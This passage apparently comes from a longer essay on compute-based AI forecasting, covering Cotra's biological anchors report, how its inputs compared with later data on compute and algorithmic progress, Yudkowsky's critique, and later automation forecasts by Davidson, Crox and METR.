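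Gwern's document makes the same distinction in a list of questions drafted by the model GPT-5.5 Pro. One question is whether animal intelligence is more like the enormous amount of computing used to train modern AI or the much smaller amount used to run it. Moravec had seen the difference in 1998. A year's training on one of the factory computers he imagined would take about 3 × 10^24 instructions, a twelfth of what Meta used. He was therefore within a factor of about ten, though he never turned the remark into a forecast.

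A test proposed by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* may help explain why the forecasts of price did better than the forecasts of ability. The test is to imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether a trend would still have held. Moore's law passes, because it is hard to think of a small change that would have broken it, short of removing the free market. They also had volunteers assess Kurzweil's predictions from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and found the predictions surprisingly good, although his own assessment of them was very inaccurate. By contrast, they found that forecasts of when AI will arrive varied widely, with no visible difference between experts and everyone else.

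The step from price to ability does badly on the same test. If few people had played video games, there would have been no cheap chips suited to neural networks, and if most writing had stayed on paper, there would have been no web text to train them on. In either case, computing would probably still have become cheaper at about the same rate. Human equivalence could then have come decades later than Moravec forecast in 1988, without any change in his chart of prices.

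## The biological anchors forecast of 2020 and its first six years

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra tried to use the price of training human-level AI to forecast when it would arrive, whereas Moravec had used the price of running it. She worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk and had asked her when such AI might arrive. Her 169-page draft report, usually called "biological anchors", is the fullest attempt so far to derive a date from the affordability argument.

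Cotra forecast "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In her model it arrives in the first year when somebody can pay for the training run:

**spending × FLOP per dollar ≥ compute required with 2020 methods / gain from better algorithms since 2020**

The dates for AlexNet and AlphaGo rest on a known training run and a fixed budget, but Cotra had to forecast the budget and guess the size of the run. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, and she expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years. She expected the most expensive run to cost $1 billion by 2025 and spending to double every two years after that, up to about 1% of GDP. She also expected better algorithms to halve the compute required every two to three years.

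### Six guesses at the size of the run

Cotra's main estimates start from the brain's computing power, which her colleague Joe Carlsmith had put between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. That range includes Moravec's 1998 figure, and Cotra worked from about 10^15. She assumed that AI would use compute ten times less efficiently than the brain, and that a human-level network would therefore need 10^16 FLOP/s and about 10^15 parameters, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3. She then estimated the compute needed to train such a network from the relation between network size and training compute in existing systems.

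The estimate of training compute depends on the "horizon", which is how long the AI must act before it finds out whether it did well. A network that can learn everything from feedback within minutes needs about 10^30 FLOP. One that needs feedback on work that takes hours requires a thousand times more, and one that needs feedback on work that takes years requires a thousand times more again.

Her other anchors don't involve training a network the size of a brain. The lifetime anchor treats growing up as the training run, with a brain computing at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about thirty years. The genome anchor assumes a very long horizon but a network with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in every nervous system since neurons appeared, assuming 10^20 animals alive at any moment, each computing at 10^5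 FLOP/s, for 10^16 seconds. These figures treat every animal as a nematode worm, because nematodes are so numerous that other animals hardly change the total.

| Anchor | Training compute with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^24 FLOP | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours | 10^33 | 30% |
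| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within years | 10^36 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The forecast assigns a 10% probability to none of the six anchors being right. A run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars in 2020, far more than the world's annual output. After including trends in compute prices, spending and algorithms, the forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

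The lifetime anchor was too low, at least at face value. In 2024, Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B with nearly forty times that much compute, and the model did not transform the economy.

### What happened to the inputs

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can score the forecast's date, but its inputs can be checked against six years of data. In 2025 John Crox compared Epoch AI's measurements with those inputs and with the inputs of a successor model by Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses that comparison to explain why the forecast now looks about twenty years too late even though its assumptions mostly held up.

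Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on the price of compute. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train; Cotra had forecast $1 billion. Neither forecaster allowed for companies training each model for longer, which added to the growth in training compute. The large error was in algorithms, which became about 3.0 times as efficient each year instead of the forecast 1.3 times.

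Multiplying raw compute by the gain from algorithms gives what forecasters call effective compute. Raw compute grew 3.6 times a year, so effective compute grew about 10.7 times. Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6 times for the two combined, which by coincidence is the same number, and which implies growth of about 2.8 times for raw compute. Alexander puts the distance to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10^12. At a steady growth rate, the time this takes is:

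**years = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth)**

| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time for a factor of 10^12 | Year, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6× | 22 years | 2042 |
| Only raw compute corrected | 4.7× | 18 years | 2038 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3× | 13 years | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7× | 12 years | 2032 |

Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the forecast's error on a logarithmic scale. Correcting that part of the error alone would have brought the forecast within about a year of the fully corrected one, as Alexander also concludes.

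Even the uncorrected sum gives 2042, ten years before Cotra's median, because it assumes steady growth, while Cotra expected growth to slow. Once spending doubles only every two years, her three trends together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, and a factor of 10^12 takes thirty years at that rate. So part of her late date came from assuming that companies would increase their spending more slowly after 2025.

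### Where 1.3 came from

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet. That requirement halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years for transformative AI, and her reasons sounded plausible. Researchers can't aim directly at transformative AI, as they could at an image benchmark, because nobody has trained a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

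Without that adjustment, the sum above gives 18 years instead of 22, so the adjustment explains only part of the error. The rest came from relying on AlexNet, an easy target that Alexander says made algorithms seem to improve more slowly than they do in the most advanced systems.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had criticised Cotra's algorithm forecast early on for resting on one paper about image classifiers, though his main argument was that her model restated Moore's law. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also objected that she had entered the halving times as single values instead of ranges, which made the forecast too narrow. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as 2030.

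Cotra had published a spreadsheet so that readers could try their own numbers, and Alexander did so in 2022. He assumed faster algorithmic progress, with the compute needed halving every year and a half, but he also slowed the fall in chip prices and cut the spending ceiling tenfold. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Because the first change made the date earlier and the other two made it later, the net shift doesn't show how much the date depended on algorithms.

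Forecasters still disagree about the rate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates for language models, in which the compute needed halves every 6 to 8 months, or falls by a factor of about three or four a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies AI risk, gives a factor of 16 to 60 a year for 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score falls after some model has reached it, and it includes improvements made after the main training run.

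Those rates can't be right for Cotra's calculation. If raw compute grew 3.6 times a year and algorithms improved 60 times a year, together they would cover twelve orders of magnitude in about five years, and transformative AI would have arrived in 2025. Matching an existing result is easier than achieving it first, because the follower knows it is possible and can often copy the method. The catch-up rate is still the relevant one for a small laboratory waiting until it can afford to reproduce last year's results.

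### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the 1990s, thought better inputs would not improve the forecast. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building a mind, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. A price chart covers only the first, and not knowing either of the others is enough to make a predicted date unreliable.

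Yudkowsky compared the method to forecasting human-level AI from electricity use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI in the year when computers could first draw 20 watts, because people know that cells and chips use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky expected brains and AI systems to use computation just as differently, and thought the comparison looked reasonable only because nobody knew how either one used it.

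His best historical case is the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The winning submission in 2007 averaged 107 models. A researcher today would put the same effort into one large network, but in 2007 wider networks helped little and deeper ones didn't train properly. Nobody had a standard way of using much more compute to get a better answer, so the price of hardware hardly mattered for that task.

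He also applied Cotra's halving time to past results. If better algorithms merely halve the compute required every two to three years, then the methods of 2006 should have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. The networks in use before the transformer should also have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice its compute. He didn't believe either of these conclusions. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with the size of the training run, which supports him on language models because a single multiplier can't describe a growing advantage.

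Yudkowsky thought any error in the forecast probably made it too late. In 1960 the least compute-intensive way known to build a mind would have been to repeat evolution, at perhaps 10^43 FLOP. By 2020 researchers had gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors, and Cotra's middle estimates were ten orders of magnitude lower. People rarely forget efficient methods, so he expected the requirement to keep falling towards what one brain uses. He thought either deep learning would succeed early, or somebody would find a better method during the thirty years it was forecast to take.

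### The replies

Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, answered that Cotra had not assumed AI would come from today's methods. Her model estimates when one expensive route becomes affordable. By then, somebody may well have taken that route or a cheaper one, so the date is a loose upper bound. Cotra expected the model to overstate the chances in the very near term, when good data or testing might still be missing, and to understate them for dates as far off as 2075.

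This is a good defence of the method, but it fits badly with how Cotra and Karnofsky used it. Cotra treated the result as a rough central estimate, and Karnofsky's median was later, around 2060. Both had added time because they thought a claim as dramatic as the arrival of transformative AI carried a burden of proof. If the model gave an upper bound, they should have moved their estimates earlier instead.

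The upper bound also holds only if a very large network would work at all. Yudkowsky suspected that the GPT design, scaled up and trained with the methods of 2021, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one might expect of a GPT-4. Language models have since gone well past GPT-4, but they used new training methods as well as more compute, so their progress isn't a clean test of scaling alone.

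Karnofsky had a better answer on electricity. He said he would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, and if programs had begun to show insect-like abilities at about the power consumption of an insect. AI had roughly that relationship to compute but not to power. This justifies charting AI progress against compute, but it doesn't establish how much compute the target requires.

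Yudkowsky also pointed to Platt's law, the joke that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away, as Cotra's had. Karnofsky thought the data fitted the joke poorly. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts, and it implied that a forecast made in 2020 would put strong AI more than thirty years away. When he left out predictions later than 2100, the median forecast put it 25 years away, and he thought the line fitted the joke tolerably. The pattern is too loose to be strong evidence for either side.

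The most useful exchange was in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that compute deserves the most attention because it had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI safety, asked whether that meant that, with enough compute, the classic search methods of chess programs could match AlphaGo or ELIZA could match GPT-3.

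Mark Xu replied that extra compute helps each method within a certain range, beyond which the returns fall steeply. New methods matter mostly because they extend that range. Kosoy pointed out that this implies researchers find a suitable method soon after the compute for it becomes affordable. Among the historical cases, the short lags in handwriting and image recognition fit this claim, but the fifteen-year lag in chess does not. Kosoy also doubted that one smooth curve would connect compute to ability across very different methods.

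In chess, whether hardware or software mattered more depends on the question. Paul Christiano used computer experiments to estimate what it would take to win the 1995 world computer championship. With modern software, a team could have won using about 50 times less compute than the actual winner, and with modern hardware it could have spent well over 1,000 times less, so hardware mattered more for matching the 1995 standard. Software mattered more for reaching the 2015 standard, because no affordable amount of compute would have brought the old software up to it. A forecast of transformative AI concerns a level that nobody has reached, so it resembles the 2015 question.

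### Scaling at run time

Yudkowsky had predicted a change of method, and by 2026 people disagreed about whether it had happened. Since 2024, "reasoning" models have worked through long chains of intermediate steps before answering, so their results improve when they use more compute at run time. Alexander sees a bend at that point in the trend in the length of tasks AI systems can finish, but considers it too small to be the shift Yudkowsky meant. Cotra's model also had no input for such a change.

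A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that this was exactly what Yudkowsky had been talking about. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times GPT-4's training compute, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Something other than bigger training runs had kept progress going, and it changed the relation between compute and results that Cotra's model depended on. Another commenter defended Cotra, arguing that running a model for longer had given the field about two years of progress almost for free, but that this can't continue over many orders of magnitude because it soon costs more than hiring a person.

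If the two-year figure is right, Alexander's argument is stronger on size. Two years of growth at 10.7 times a year is a factor of about 114, or two of the twelve orders of magnitude, while the error in algorithms moved the simple sum by nine years. Spending compute at run time was not new either, since AlphaGo had already gained much of its strength from searching during play.

But the exchange does show that affordability dates can be too late. They are based only on the cost of the training run, and a system may be able to make up for less training by working longer on each problem.

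The critic also attacked the averaging. Alexander had pointed out that the highest and lowest anchors cancel, so the middle one alone gives almost the same date. The critic argued that an anchor whose compute came almost entirely from nematodes showed that the process for producing anchors had gone wrong, which was a reason to distrust the middle one as well. Nobody can settle this yet. The record so far shows only that AI kept improving as effective compute grew, which supports the chart more than any particular compute threshold on it.

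### Moving the finishing line

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) kept Cotra's framework but changed how AI arrives. Cotra's model has transformative AI arrive all at once, while in Davidson's, AI becomes able to do a growing share of the world's cognitive work and speeds up its own development by helping with research. Open Philanthropy reports his best guess that going from 20% of that work to all of it would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. Letting AI help with research brought the median date forward by about ten years, to the early 2040s.

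Crox made two changes to this model. The first was to use Epoch AI's numbers for growth in compute and algorithms, which were faster and moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The second was to lower the compute requirement from Davidson's 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, a reduction of about 5,000 times. Crox judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and measured forward from their effective compute using Davidson's estimate of a gap of about six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100%. With both changes the model gave late 2028, and the average over slower and faster scenarios was 2030. Alexander attributes the 2030 date to the first change alone.

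The 2.5% estimate is the weak point. Crox gave a range of 1% to 10% and admitted that it was hard to ground in evidence. In his fastest scenario, AI could automate every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened. Still, he started from something people could observe in working systems, which Cotra could not do in 2020.

| Forecast | What arrives | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | 2052 |
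| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI able to do all economic tasks | 2040 to 2043 |
| Crox, 2025 | AI able to do all economic tasks | about 2030 |
| METR, 2026 | AI doing 99% of AI research | about 2032 |

The newest forecast in the table is *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do by themselves. The model samples its inputs from ranges, as Hobbhahn had asked Cotra to do. It assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, with growth then slowing gradually to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. Most of its forty sample runs reach 99% automation by the early to mid-2030s. Its target is narrower than Cotra's, so the dates aren't strictly comparable.

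The compute needed to match AlexNet's result varied by a factor of about 260 depending on what the researchers knew, and in Go better methods cut the compute needed fifty-fold within two years. In both cases a forecaster could look up the size of the winning run afterwards. Cotra's six anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, and Crox changed the compute requirement 5,000-fold before anyone had built the system being forecast. How much such a correction changes the date depends on how fast effective compute is growing. At the 3.6 times a year that Cotra and Davidson expected, a factor of 5,000 shifts the date by nearly seven years, and at the measured 10.7 times a year it shifts the date by less than four.
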